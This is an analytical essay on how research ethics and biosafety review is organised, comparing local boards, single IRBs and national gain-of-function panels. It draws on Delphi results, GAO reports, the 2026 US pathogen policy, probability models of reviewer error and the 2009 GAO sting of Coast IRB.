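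*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies through 35 boards. Four boards wanted a change to the protocol, and 15 wanted changes to the consent documents. Of the 65 changes to those documents, 23 were about readability, syntax, usage or grammar.

These counts have limits. If a board makes 100 trivial changes and one change that prevents a serious injury, it has done something useful that an average would not show. Researchers who know an area may also have adapted their plans before applying, perhaps after an informal consultation. Trials of a standard type may have few local complications anyway. An interviewee in the 2019 study thought local context made little difference to trials of "another diabetes drug" or another stent, which suggests it could matter more in, say, a study of drug use in one neighbourhood.

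More damagingly, local boards may not know their communities very well. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* cites studies at academic health centres in which board members who were not scientists or came from outside the institution felt ill prepared to contribute and not respected. In *Institutional community engagement leader perspectives on supporting ethical community-engaged research*, people whose job is to connect universities with local communities said that IRBs often failed to appreciate what community perspectives could add to research.

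A local board may also lack local knowledge. Klitzman and colleagues note that many academic centres have become sprawling health systems whose hospitals and clinics serve very different populations. The board at the main hospital may know little about a clinic two hours away, and would have to ask about it just as a central board would.

### What experts want from local context review

Morain and colleagues asked people with experience of multisite research what they think local context review is for. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate statements, see how the others answered, and rate them again. The panel included heads of university research-protection programmes, people from commercial and government boards, investigators, and community representatives. Twenty-one of them took part in the first round in autumn 2023, 20 in the second, and 18 in the third, which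 ended in May 2024.

The article gives no fixed percentage for consensus. A proposed goal advanced to the second round if a majority of the panel agreed with it in the first. One goal, promoting procedural justice, did not advance. The table shows how many of the 20 panellists strongly or somewhat agreed with each statement in the second round.

| Statement | Panellists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Local context review should protect the rights and welfare of local participants | 18 |
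| It should ensure compliance with laws and policies | 15 |
| It should assess whether the study is feasible | 11 |
| It should promote the quality of research | 10 |
| Current processes deal adequately with state and local laws | 16 |
| They deal adequately with the institution's characteristics | 14 |
| They deal adequately with the investigator and research team | 12 |
| They deal adequately with the characteristics of participants and populations | 9 |

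Most panellists also agreed that all four types of information in the lower half of the table belonged in the review. But when they had to choose the review's most important goal, ten picked compliance, nine picked protecting participants and one picked feasibility. So half the panel saw local context review mainly as a legal check. Some panellists suggested leaving that check to the institution's lawyers, which would be sensible if compliance were the main purpose.

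The panel's confidence was highest for laws, which are easy to write down, and lowest for populations. In a group of 20, the gap between 16 and 14 means little, but the gap between 16 and 9 is harder to dismiss. Defenders of local review, too, most often say that a central board lacks knowledge of participants. Panellists complained that nobody had specified which characteristics boards should consider, that there were no standard tools for identifying them, and that many IRB offices had too few staff to do this properly.

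Panellists agreed much less about when to exempt a study from single review. Of 13 types of study, only non-clinical studies in which the sites do different things won a majority in the second round, with 12 votes. Studies of unique ethnic or religious groups received eight. For each of the six types that reached the second round, at least one panellist strongly favoured an exemption and at least one strongly opposed it. In the third round, 11 of the 18 panellists preferred to decide exemptions case by case.

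### What fits on a form

The local-issues form that SMART IRB suggested when Klitzman and colleagues wrote had only three questions, about state laws the board should consider, community or cultural differences that needed attention, and whether 18 was the age of majority at the site. A hospital's research office can answer the legal questions once and reuse most of the answers. The question about culture is much harder because the answer depends on the study.

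The Catholic participants show why. Someone at the hospital knew that many local people avoided meat on Fridays, and someone at the board knew what was on the trial's menu, but only a person who knew both facts could see the problem. Neither a research office filling in a general form nor a board reading the protocol would have had reason to bring up Fridays. OHRP's *Effectively Managing Local Context Concerns in Single IRB Review* (2020) describes a federal workshop where Jonathan Green of NIH planned to raise the same difficulty, that researchers may not think a difference in local practice is worth mentioning and the board may not detect it.

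The Trial Innovation Network uses three more thorough questionnaires, which cover the institution, the study and the investigator's plans. Its boards still often learned about differences in usual care "haphazardly", through conversations with staff at the sites, and they began adding questions written for each study. Even these questions mainly capture conditions when a hospital joins, and Johnson and colleagues say it is hard to collect relevant local information later. If the rural hospital hires a neurologist halfway through the migraine trial and starts prescribing preventive medicines, the board may not hear about it.

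Other boards use different forms. Green, Goodman and colleagues found little uniformity in what single boards asked or what hospitals told them. They warned that a board with poor information might approve research that breaks state law, or accept a treatment as standard at a hospital where it isn't.

Klitzman and colleagues propose a longer list of questions. They would ask what share of potential participants mainly speak a language other than English, whether people have dietary or religious restrictions, how far they live from the clinic, and how the payment compares with the local cost of living. They would also ask about pharmacy hours, how many other studies the team is running, and whether anyone has concerns about the researcher that aren't formally documented. The answers would probably have revealed the Navajo speakers, the Friday meals and the $100 payment. The question about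 undocumented concerns is less promising, because a hospital would have to document them to answer it.

Longer forms also take more work at every site, and Klitzman and colleagues acknowledge that gathering local information may make single review save less than its supporters expected. The board could reduce this work by reading the protocol first and then asking each hospital only about the facts on which that study depends. Some single boards already do something like this. One director's board asks whether an area has a large Spanish-speaking population even if the site hasn't mentioned one. Others appoint a liaison to the sites, and one staff member looked up clinics on online maps. This approach still depends on hospitals answering, and interviewees said that some contributed regularly while others rarely said anything.

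Some local knowledge is hard for a central board to get even when it asks good questions and hospitals are willing to answer. The board may have trouble finding out whether researchers are overstudying a particular population, because that depends on all the other studies recruiting there. A community may also remember an abusive study. A hospital can describe that study in a paragraph, but it can't easily predict how people will feel about a new one that resembles it in some ways and not in others, so someone has to ask them.

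The FDA allows some studies of emergency treatments to enrol patients who are too ill to consent, but the researchers must consult the community extensively, and regulators encourage the IRB to take an active part. Participants in a workshop described by Green, Goodman and colleagues doubted that one board could do this well in many distant cities. Local staff could hold the meetings and report to the board, but it would then hear objections second-hand from people who want the study to go ahead.

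In 2019, Klitzman and colleagues knew of no published research that had directly examined how well single boards dealt with local issues. Researchers could test this fairly simply by choosing a protocol and a hospital where several local facts are known to matter, then giving the application to the hospital's own board and to some single boards that use different questionnaires. Counting how many of the facts each board found would show what local boards know and how much of it a central board can learn by asking.

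### When a community has the right to decide

American Indian and Alaska Native tribes are sovereign nations with a right to oversee research on their citizens, as *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* explains, so their claim to local review does not depend on having better local knowledge. The United States recognises 574 tribes, according to *Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty*. Many have an IRB or a tribal council that must approve research in addition to the university's IRB, according to *A framework for enhancing ethical genomic research with Indigenous communities*.

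*Self-Determination in Health Research* describes the history behind this right, in which government policies, including forced relocation and boarding schools, did lasting damage to Native people's health. A 1975 law let tribes contract with the federal government to run their own health and education services, and many tribes now own the clinics where researchers want to recruit.

Tribal boards may also review things that the Common Rule leaves out. *Community Protections in American Indian and Alaska Native Participatory Research* reports that they can require approval of every publication and presentation, and can consider harm to the tribe as well as to individuals. For example, a study that accurately reports a high rate of alcoholism in a named tribe might injure none of its participants but make employers warier of hiring anyone from the tribe. An ordinary IRB could easily treat this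 harm as outside its job.

Even with better information, a central board could not replace a tribal one where tribal law requires the tribe's own approval. Knowing the tribe's history would be enough to set suitable consent rules for the leftover blood in the earlier example, but a central board can't give the tribe's approval, however well it predicts what the tribe would say. This argument doesn't easily apply to ordinary hospitals, because a hospital chooses its own board and its patients never gave that board authority to speak for them.

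When a study involves only one tribe, the tribe can keep its authority under single review. *Culturally Responsive Opioid and Other Drug Prevention for American Indian/Alaska Native People* describes a trial for which the Cherokee Nation's IRB is the single IRB. The research team must submit its papers and presentations to that board, and the university partner, Emory, needs the Cherokee Nation's permission to use the data.

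It is less clear who should approve research off tribal land, such as at a city hospital that may enrol people from dozens of tribes. The 36 people at the genetics workshop saw solidarity as a basic reason for tribes to review research on Native people wherever they live. But if researchers needed approval from every tribe whose members might enrol, the easiest solution would be to exclude Native patients, and the workshop's organisers wanted them included. Individuals might also want to join a study that their tribe had rejected.

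About 400 other tribes have no federal recognition. *A framework for enhancing ethical genomic research* argues that researchers should respect these groups' governance too, but a group without legal recognition may depend on researchers choosing to consult it.

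## Where rare expertise should sit: biosafety committees and national panels

Local committees often know their community better than a central committee does, but they usually have less access to rare technical knowledge. Few people can judge whether a set of mutations will let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals, and most institutions do not employ any of them. A local committee may see such a proposal only once in many years, so its members get little practice at judging one.

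The best-known proposals of this kind came from two virologists, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had "Unacceptable" Biosafety Protocols* (2022) recounts how they separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. A local committee that approves such work is also deciding for people far from the laboratory, whom an accident could harm.

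### How often a committee meets a hard case

Suppose 400 institutions do biological research, and 20 proposals a year carry the most serious kind of risk. If the proposals are spread evenly, each local committee sees one every 20 years on average. A member who serves for five years has about a 22 percent chance of seeing one. A national panel would see all 20 every year.

Real cases cluster at a few institutions. If ten universities with large virology departments produce half of the 20, their committees each see one a year on average, and each of the other 390 sees one every 39 years. So some local committees do get practice, but they are at the institutions with the most to lose from a refusal. The person at the university who best understands a proposed experiment may also be the one proposing it.

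A panel with a large caseload can compare applications. It might notice, for example, that one applicant is using a weakened strain to answer a question that another wants to study in the dangerous strain. But a large caseload doesn't guarantee good judgement. Serious accidents are rare, so a panel that approved a reckless experiment would usually never find out about its mistake.

### What biosafety committees have to work with

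According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA required institutions with NIH funding to set up institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). An IBC needs at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community.

*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* explains that the investigator makes the first risk assessment and proposes the containment, meaning the barriers and working practices that keep an organism in. There are four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 for the least dangerous work to BSL-4 for the most. The committee then checks the proposed level, the staff's training, the equipment and the plans for spills. Because this review starts from the investigator's own estimate of the danger, a committee without a virologist has little basis for challenging it.

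Biosafety staff may also have less time for biosafety work than before. *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* compares surveys from 2013 to 2024. The share of respondents who spent a quarter or less of their time on biosafety rose from 24.5 to 39.4 percent, while the share who spent more than three-quarters fell from 42 to 34 percent. But teams also grew, and the share of respondents working alone fell from 30 to 18 percent, so institutions may have spread the work over more people. The working-time figures for 2023 and 2024 are identical to two decimal places, which suggests that one set may be a copying error.

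*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a 2024 survey of biosafety professionals and IBC contacts about the oversight of high-risk research. About half of the 1,096 people who received it replied. A survey like this can reveal gaps in knowledge, but not whether two committees would assign the same biosafety level to the same experiment. That would take a test like the one Plous and Herzog ran on animal committees. Without one, we can only guess whether IBCs disagree as much as the animal committees did, or less because they share a four-level scale.

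### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a virologist at a mid-sized university plans two experiments. In one, she will add a gene for a fluorescent protein to a harmless laboratory bacterium. In the other, she will look for mutations that help a bird flu virus infect mammals.

If local committees decide everything, the same five or ten people judge both a researcher's routine experiments and her unusual ones. They know her laboratory and can inspect it the same week, but while they have probably approved dozens of similar routine experiments, they have probably never approved anything like the unusual ones.

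Alternatively, the local committee could approve the bacterium and pass the flu experiment to a national panel. The panel would build up experience, and routine work wouldn't have to wait for it. But someone local would have to recognise that the flu experiment is a grave case, which takes some expertise.

A national body could also sort organisms and common types of experiment into risk classes in advance. The local committee would then look up the class and check that the laboratory meets its requirements. This would let hundreds of committees reuse one expert judgement, but it would work badly for experiments the national body did not anticipate.

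### Four projects in seven years

The United States has tried central review for the most dangerous research. In 2017 HHS set up a department-level review for research that would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent and that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the process. The funding agency screened the proposals it was considering and referred any such research to a group of HHS officials. The group weighed the risks and benefits, asked whether a safer method could answer the same question, and checked the institution's safety record. It then made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

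ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page by the HHS office that coordinated the group, lists every project it reviewed.

| Project | Referred | Group's conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 flu | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| Transmissibility of bird flu in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| Network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | Funded without that work |
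| Undisclosed | 2024 | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | Not funded |

The two approved projects had passed scientific review in 2013. In October 2014 the government paused funding for this kind of research while it decided how to regulate it, and funding for the projects' enhancement work did not resume until 2019. Most of that delay came before the group received the projects. The published dates show only that the projects were referred to the group in 2018 and funded in 2019.

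Four projects in seven years is too few for a panel to build up much experience. Perhaps hardly anyone proposes such research. But the 2014 pause, which covered certain work on influenza and two coronaviruses, had applied to 21 projects, so the number of cases depends heavily on how officials define the research that needs review. GAO found that HHS had not defined it clearly. Agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen. One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean more likely than not, while others might read it as certain. NIH officials considered the criteria clear, but the NIH institute that made the first three referrals had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer doubtful cases.

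The group saw only the cases that funding agencies sent it, so it could not correct an agency that read the phrase too narrowly. This is the main weakness of passing cases upward, and adding better experts to the panel does not fix it.

Secrecy caused more public anger. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments* quotes the journal *Science*, which had revealed the first two approvals. Opponents attacked the government in the *Washington Post* for not disclosing them. Officials then publicised the projects but did not release the risk reviews.

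HHS also kept the group's membership confidential. Its officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research, and that confidentiality protected applicants' intellectual property and let reviewers speak frankly. These are serious reasons for withholding names, but they don't explain why HHS withheld members' qualifications. GAO could not assess whether the group had the right expertise, even though expertise was the reason for having the group. GAO recommended publishing non-sensitive information about the members and how they applied the criteria. HHS had not done so as of December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

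Official accounts of one of the four decisions conflict. ASPR says the group found the enhancement work in the third project unacceptable as proposed. GAO's 2023 report states that the group found the project acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the review itself.

### The 2025 order and the policy that replaced the old rules

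The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect, according to Reason (2025). In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy. NIH suspended funding for affected projects in June. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that there were 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

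The new policy, United States Government (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and replaces the 2017 guidance behind HHS's review as well as the 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or carries a substantial risk of one, and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. Research that only might lead to one of them counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund after a further review:

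1. The investigator declares in writing whether the proposal falls into either category.
2. If it might, the investigator and a local review entity, with at least five members who know enough life science to judge it, analyse the risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is considering funding the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
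4. A single national panel makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or 30 in an expedited review.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the local entity checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan.

This addresses several of the old complaints. The government must name the panel's members, and the panel must report publicly each year on its recommendations. The panel may also audit up to 25 percent of the declarations that a proposal is *not* dangerous, so it can find cases that nobody sent. If an institution wrongly cleared three projects and the panel audited a random quarter of declarations, it would have a 58 percent chance of examining at least one of the three (1 − 0.75³), though the auditors would still have to spot the problem in the paperwork.

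The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires review where there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but the boundary between the two remains hard to find. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports an objection from the microbiology society ASM that the policy's broad categories would hinder the response to outbreaks.

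The policy may also recreate the local shortage of expertise. CITI Program, a provider of research training, points out that one passage of the policy requires a review entity only at institutions whose research could be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. Under the second reading, the 400 institutions in the earlier example would need at least 2,000 qualified reviewers, most of whom would never review a case.

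The national panel could instead have too many cases. If all 40 suspended projects went to it, it would start with ten times as many cases as the old group ever reviewed. Many would concern tuberculosis, and a panel of mainly flu specialists would be little better equipped to review those than a good local committee.

The deadline for setting up the panel was 18 October, and agencies' guidance was due a month later. ASPR names none of the panel's members on its page, but says a federally funded research centre will run it to protect the panel's independence. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the suspension continues until both the guidance and the panel are in place. According to Reason, an oversight body fully outside the department that funds the research would need an act of Congress. Members of both houses introduced bills for an independent board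 in March 2025.

### Classifying a risk once

Germany comes closer to classifying risks nationally and applying the classes locally. Its Genetic Engineering Act sorts laboratory work into four safety levels. An expert body, the Central Committee on Biological Safety, advises on which level a type of work belongs in and publishes general opinions on particular organisms and common experiments. Laboratories and the state authorities that license them can then treat comparable work the same way without asking the committee again. If an authority asks about unfamiliar work and then departs from the committee's opinion, it must give written reasons.

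The virologist's fluorescent bacterium would be simple to review under this system because someone settled the question long ago, so the committee could use its expertise on the flu experiment. The laboratory would still need local inspection, because the people writing a national opinion can specify an airlock without knowing that its door sticks.

In the United States, NIH already sorts agents into four risk groups, and the Federal Select Agent Program lists especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. This list can be precise enough to separate strains of the same virus. As of GAO's 2023 report, the list included the strain of mpox that kills about 10 percent of patients but not the milder strain behind the 2022 outbreak. But officials told GAO that listing the virus that causes COVID-19 would have burdened diagnostic laboratories and clinics with reports and inspections during the pandemic.

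NIH began a "modernization" of its biosafety rules in September 2025 and published a draft policy in August 2026. Under the proposed changes, summarised in NIH (2026), biosafety committees would cover all research with biohazards that could harm human health, whether or not it involves genetic modification. One or a few members could approve specified low-risk work on behalf of the whole committee, which the current rules forbid. Delegating these approvals would free time for harder cases, though the wider scope would use up some of it.

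The draft also includes a small version of the German approach. At present, a local committee needs NIH's approval to lower the containment for any project. Under the draft, NIH would decide the first request for an agent in the two most dangerous risk groups. Once NIH had approved lower containment for that agent, local committees could approve it themselves. But NIH might approve the first request partly because of that laboratory's unusual safeguards, and a later committee might apply the decision to a laboratory without them. NIH could reduce this risk by publishing its reasons with each approval.

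Institutions would also have to use a standard template for IBC minutes and post all incident reports online. Researchers could then compare the containment that different committees require for similar work, and committees could learn from accidents elsewhere. NIH set a deadline of 19 October for responses (*Request for Comment*, 2026) and planned a final policy for the autumn (*Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026). There was no sign of one in early December.

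NIH's draft would let local committees rely more on settled classes of work, while the July policy explicitly moves away from lists and has every investigator judge the possible consequences. The two reforms could work together, because lists suit common experiments and case-by-case judgement suits new ones. But the harder task of judging new experiments falls first to the investigator and the local reviewers, who have had the least practice at it.

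### Children's research and the choice of board

Single review of human research can also gain or lose expertise, depending on which board does the review. Some boards review trials in children every month, while some at general hospitals rarely do.

*Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* describes a trial at 18 American children's hospitals that began in 2019. None of the hospitals, including the lead investigator's own, would serve as the single review board. Commercial boards quoted the team between $85,000 and $140,000, and it hired an experienced one. Many of the hospitals still insisted on reviewing the protocol themselves, and approval took months longer than planned.

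The formal decision therefore passed from 18 institutions that specialise in children to a commercial board. That board may have reviewed more paediatric trials than any of them, and the article doesn't compare the quality of the reviews, so it isn't clear whether it did worse. But the team could choose only from boards that were willing, and willingness depends on staff and money as well as on knowledge of children.

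The article suggests that a board unfamiliar with a treatment may be more cautious about it. That is plausible, but there were too few British committees flagged for paediatrics to show whether specialists decide differently. A small hospital with little paediatric experience would probably gain from relying on a children's hospital's board. In the longer term, according to the article, only a few well-resourced hospitals may be able to take part. They could become overloaded, which would push more trials towards commercial boards. Local boards that stop reviewing children's studies would presumably also lose the skill, and so be less able to notice a single board's mistakes.

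A funding agency could prevent some of this by naming a board with paediatric experience, and paying for it, before it awards the grant.

### When the experts share a view

A national panel's members may all belong to one school of thought, and nobody of equal standing reviews the same proposals to catch their mistakes. The choice of members could change how a panel judges pathogen research. GAO interviewed eight experts for its 2026 report. Seven thought the disputed research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. A panel drawn from the four who thought it had helped would see large benefits to weigh against the risks, while the other four would see few, and either panel could be unanimous. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked of the new panel "who chooses who sits at the table".

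Going back to local committees would not solve this. They rarely see one another's decisions, so a committee that gets a case wrong seldom learns that another got it right. Many would also depend on the applicant to explain the science, and adding reviewers helps little if they all miss the same problems.

The national panel would be better if it included people who disagree about the research. The July policy requires members from many fields, including microbiology, ethics, public health and law enforcement. That helps, but two microbiologists can disagree about this research more than a microbiologist and an ethicist do. Germany's committee also includes people from outside science, such as representatives of trade unions and environmental groups. The American panel could go further by appointing known critics and supporters of the research and publishing their dissents, which the policy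 does not require.

A second group of experts could also review some of the panel's cases, such as five out of 20 a year, without knowing the panel's answers. Frequent disagreement would show that the result depended on who sat on the panel. Agreement would be more reassuring if a different institution had chosen the second group.

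## How the number of reviewers changes the errors

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistake but can also make a new one. Reviewers can err by passing harmful projects or by blocking good ones. Adding reviewers often makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. Which error becomes rarer depends on how many of the reviewers have to approve.

### One approval or all of them

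Suppose each of n reviewers wrongly passes a harmful project with probability p and wrongly blocks a good one with probability q, and their mistakes are independent.

If a single approval is enough, a harmful project goes ahead unless all n reviewers reject it. Each reviewer rejects it with probability 1 − p, so it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A good project nearly always goes ahead, because all n reviewers would have to reject it by mistake, which has probability qⁿ.

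If every reviewer must approve, a harmful project gets through only when all n reviewers miss the problem, which has probability pⁿ. But a good project also needs every reviewer's approval, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table gives the results when both error rates are 10 percent.

| Rule | Harmful project passes | Good project passes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 90% |
| Five reviewers, one approval is enough | 41% | 99.999% |
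| Five reviewers, three must approve | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Five reviewers, all must approve | 0.001% | 59% |

Five reviewers who must all agree pass harmful projects 10,000 times less often than one reviewer does, but they also block 41 percent of the good ones. If a majority of the five decides instead, both errors are rarer than with one reviewer.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz analysed how an organisation's structure affects the way its members' errors add up. They call a system a polyarchy if one approval is enough, and a hierarchy if approval is needed at every level. Committees fall in between. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they showed that a simple majority is the best rule if reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and if a project picked at random would do as much good as harm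 on average.

Their general condition is easiest to follow with odds. Suppose one project in ten is harmful, so the odds that a project is good start at 9 to 1. With error rates of 10 percent, each approval multiplies the odds by 9 and each refusal divides them by 9. Three approvals and two refusals bring the odds to 81 to 1, and four approvals and one refusal bring them to 6,561 to 1. So requiring three approvals out of five is the best rule if a harmful project does between one and 81 times as much damage as a good one does good. Requiring four is best between 81 and 6,561 times, and requiring all five is best only above that. An experiment that might start a pandemic could exceed 6,561 times, but a bad survey would fall far short of it.

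If two reviewers disagree, the approval and the refusal cancel out, and the odds that the project is good return to what they were before the review. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) concludes from such cases that if a project would go ahead even after a split decision, there is no point in asking the second reviewer once the first has approved.

In these models, reviewers can only vote yes or no. Members of real committees also give reasons, and a good reason can matter more than several votes. In the migraine example, a single member who knew about the blood thinner could change everyone else's mind.

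### Mistakes that reviewers share

The 0.001 percent figure depends on the reviewers making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half of each reviewer's 10 percent miss rate comes from hazards that none of the five knows about. They then all miss the same 5 percent of harmful projects, and their remaining mistakes are independent. If all five must approve a project, they would pass just over 5 percent of harmful projects, about 5,000 times as many as before.

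Most of the remaining benefit comes from the second reviewer, who cuts the error rate from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. The other three together cut it by less than 0.3 percentage points. No number of similar reviewers could get the rate below 5 percent, but someone with different knowledge could. A committee of five ethicists would probably gain more from adding a pharmacologist than from adding a sixth ethicist.

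Shared mistakes do less damage when one approval is enough. In the same example, they lower the chance that at least one of the five reviewers passes a harmful project from 41 to about 28 percent, because reviewers who think alike give the project fewer separate chances of approval.

### When the most optimistic person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) applies the one-approval formula to people who can each act alone. In one example, any of 20 countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects all 20.

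In the paper's model, unselfish people each estimate a project's value with a random error that is as likely to be negative as positive. The person with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50 percent.

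One remedy is for each person to allow for this, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth. In one version of the model, a person in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and a person in a group of four only if it is above 1. Another remedy is to let one member decide for the group, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. Like single review, this removes the bias towards action but makes the group depend on one person's judgement.

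The curse also works in reverse. If any member can veto a project, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group does too little.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, disagrees with the advice to conform and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support it. The model also leaves out an important case, in which most of a group shares a mistaken objection and the person who ignores it is right. This is a good argument for letting scientists pursue unpopular theories. It is weaker when a mistake could hurt people who had no say, such as when each laboratory decides for itself whether to make a virus more transmissible, or each AI developer decides whether to release a dangerous model.

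### Ten local boards or one

In local review, every board reads the protocol, but each decides only for its own hospital. If one board refuses, the study loses that site and continues at the others, so it does not need every board's approval.

Suppose the neurologist's trial will run at ten hospitals, and boards again have error rates of 10 percent. The table compares ten independent local boards with a single board that decides for all ten.

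| | Ten local boards | One board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harmful trial runs somewhere | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that a harmful trial runs at all ten hospitals | Almost none | 10% |
| Average number of hospitals that run a harmful trial | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a good trial runs nowhere | Almost none | 10% |
| Average number of hospitals that run a good trial | 9 | 9 |

On average, the same number of patients are enrolled in harmful trials under either system, but local review produces frequent small failures instead of the rare large ones seen under single review. If a trial endangers only its own participants, local review has a slight advantage, since an injury at one hospital can serve as a warning before the trial reaches many others. Local review does much worse if an accident at one site could harm people everywhere, as with a pandemic virus, because the danger then depends on whether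 the work happens at all.

Good trials fare better under local review in this example because a trial that one hospital's board rejects can usually recruit more patients at the other nine. If a single central board wrongly rejects a trial, it is over unless the neurologist can find another board.

### Which board gets the case

If a quarter of boards would reject a study, as three of the 12 British committees did with the neonatal trial, whether it is approved under single review depends on which board gets it.

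A vote among several boards would reduce the role of luck. With three independent boards, the chance that at least two reject the study is 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 16 percent. With five boards, the chance that a majority rejects it is 10 percent. In the three-board version, the third board would have to meet only if the first two disagreed. That would happen 37.5 percent of the time, so a study would need an average of about 2.4 reviews rather than three.

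Voting helps least with the most divisive proposals. If 40 percent of boards would reject a study, a majority vote of three boards would still reject it 35 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five would reject it 32 percent of the time.

Majority voting also helps only if the majority is right, because it makes the more common opinion win more often. If the quarter of boards that would reject the study have noticed a real danger, a single board has a 25 percent chance of stopping the study, while a majority vote of five boards has only a 10 percent chance.

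### A fake device and three real boards

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested what happens when several boards see a dangerous protocol. They invented a device to help women heal after surgery and a company whose only premises were a mailbox. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that they sent three independent boards a vague protocol for testing the device, along with a forged medical licence and an invented CV for the researcher.

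The investigators told the first board that the FDA had already cleared the device. The board didn't check the FDA's online database, which would have shown no such clearance. It accepted the claim as evidence that the device needed no further risk assessment, and it never saw the animal studies that the protocol mentioned. It asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, then approved the trial unanimously, describing the device in its minutes as "probably very safe".

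The second board asked for the results of the animal studies, and its manager worried that the device could cause infections or even sepsis. The third board asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and one of its members later called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Both boards rejected the protocol. The investigators lacked the expertise to answer their questions, so they withdrew it from both. But they still had the first board's approval, and a real company could have used it to start testing the device on women.

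The three boards in GAO's test shared a blind spot, since none of them questioned the licence or the CV. Sending the protocol to more boards of the same kind might not have exposed the fake researcher, but a call to the state's licensing authority probably would have. The test can't show how often boards fail, because it covered only three, and GAO had picked boards that asked for relatively little paperwork at the start.

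The investigators also set up a fake board and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company asked the board to approve a new clinic for its ongoing trials of invasive surgery, and five others asked about the board's services. The surgery trials were privately funded and didn't involve any products that the FDA regulates, so the fake board could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency. The investigators could also have used the board to approve their own device.

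The board that approved the device was Coast IRB of Colorado Springs. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that the FDA found five violations, several large customers left, and Coast decided to close about a month after the hearing. The closure could have affected roughly 300 studies and 3,000 investigators. A board can therefore lose its business over a bad decision, but Coast's customers left only after Congress's auditors had exposed the decision.

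### Trying another board after a refusal

Reviewer shopping means choosing a lenient board, or trying one board after another until one approves. It lets a project go ahead if any one board approves it. If each board wrongly passes 10 percent of harmful projects, a company willing to try five boards has a 41 percent chance of getting a harmful project through.

Going to a second board can correct a mistake, since a good project that one board has wrongly refused has a 90 percent chance of approval at the next. But a board that doesn't know about earlier refusals will trust the project too much. Using the earlier odds, the odds are 81 to 1 that a project approved by the first board is good. If two boards refuse a project and a third approves it, the odds are even, yet the company can show patients and hospitals the same approval in both cases.

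A rule could require applicants to disclose earlier refusals, so that the next board would know to review the application more closely. Without such a rule, boards may not hear about each other's decisions. When GAO contacted the second board after the test, someone there asked, "Did somebody else approve it?"

Disclosure wouldn't stop a company from picking a lenient board. Local review limits this because university researchers usually have to use their own university's board, although a company can still choose which hospitals to approach. Under single review, one board decides for every site, so it matters more who chooses the board. A funding agency that names the board has less reason to want a lenient one than a company seeking approval for its own drug.

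### Boards that depend on their clients

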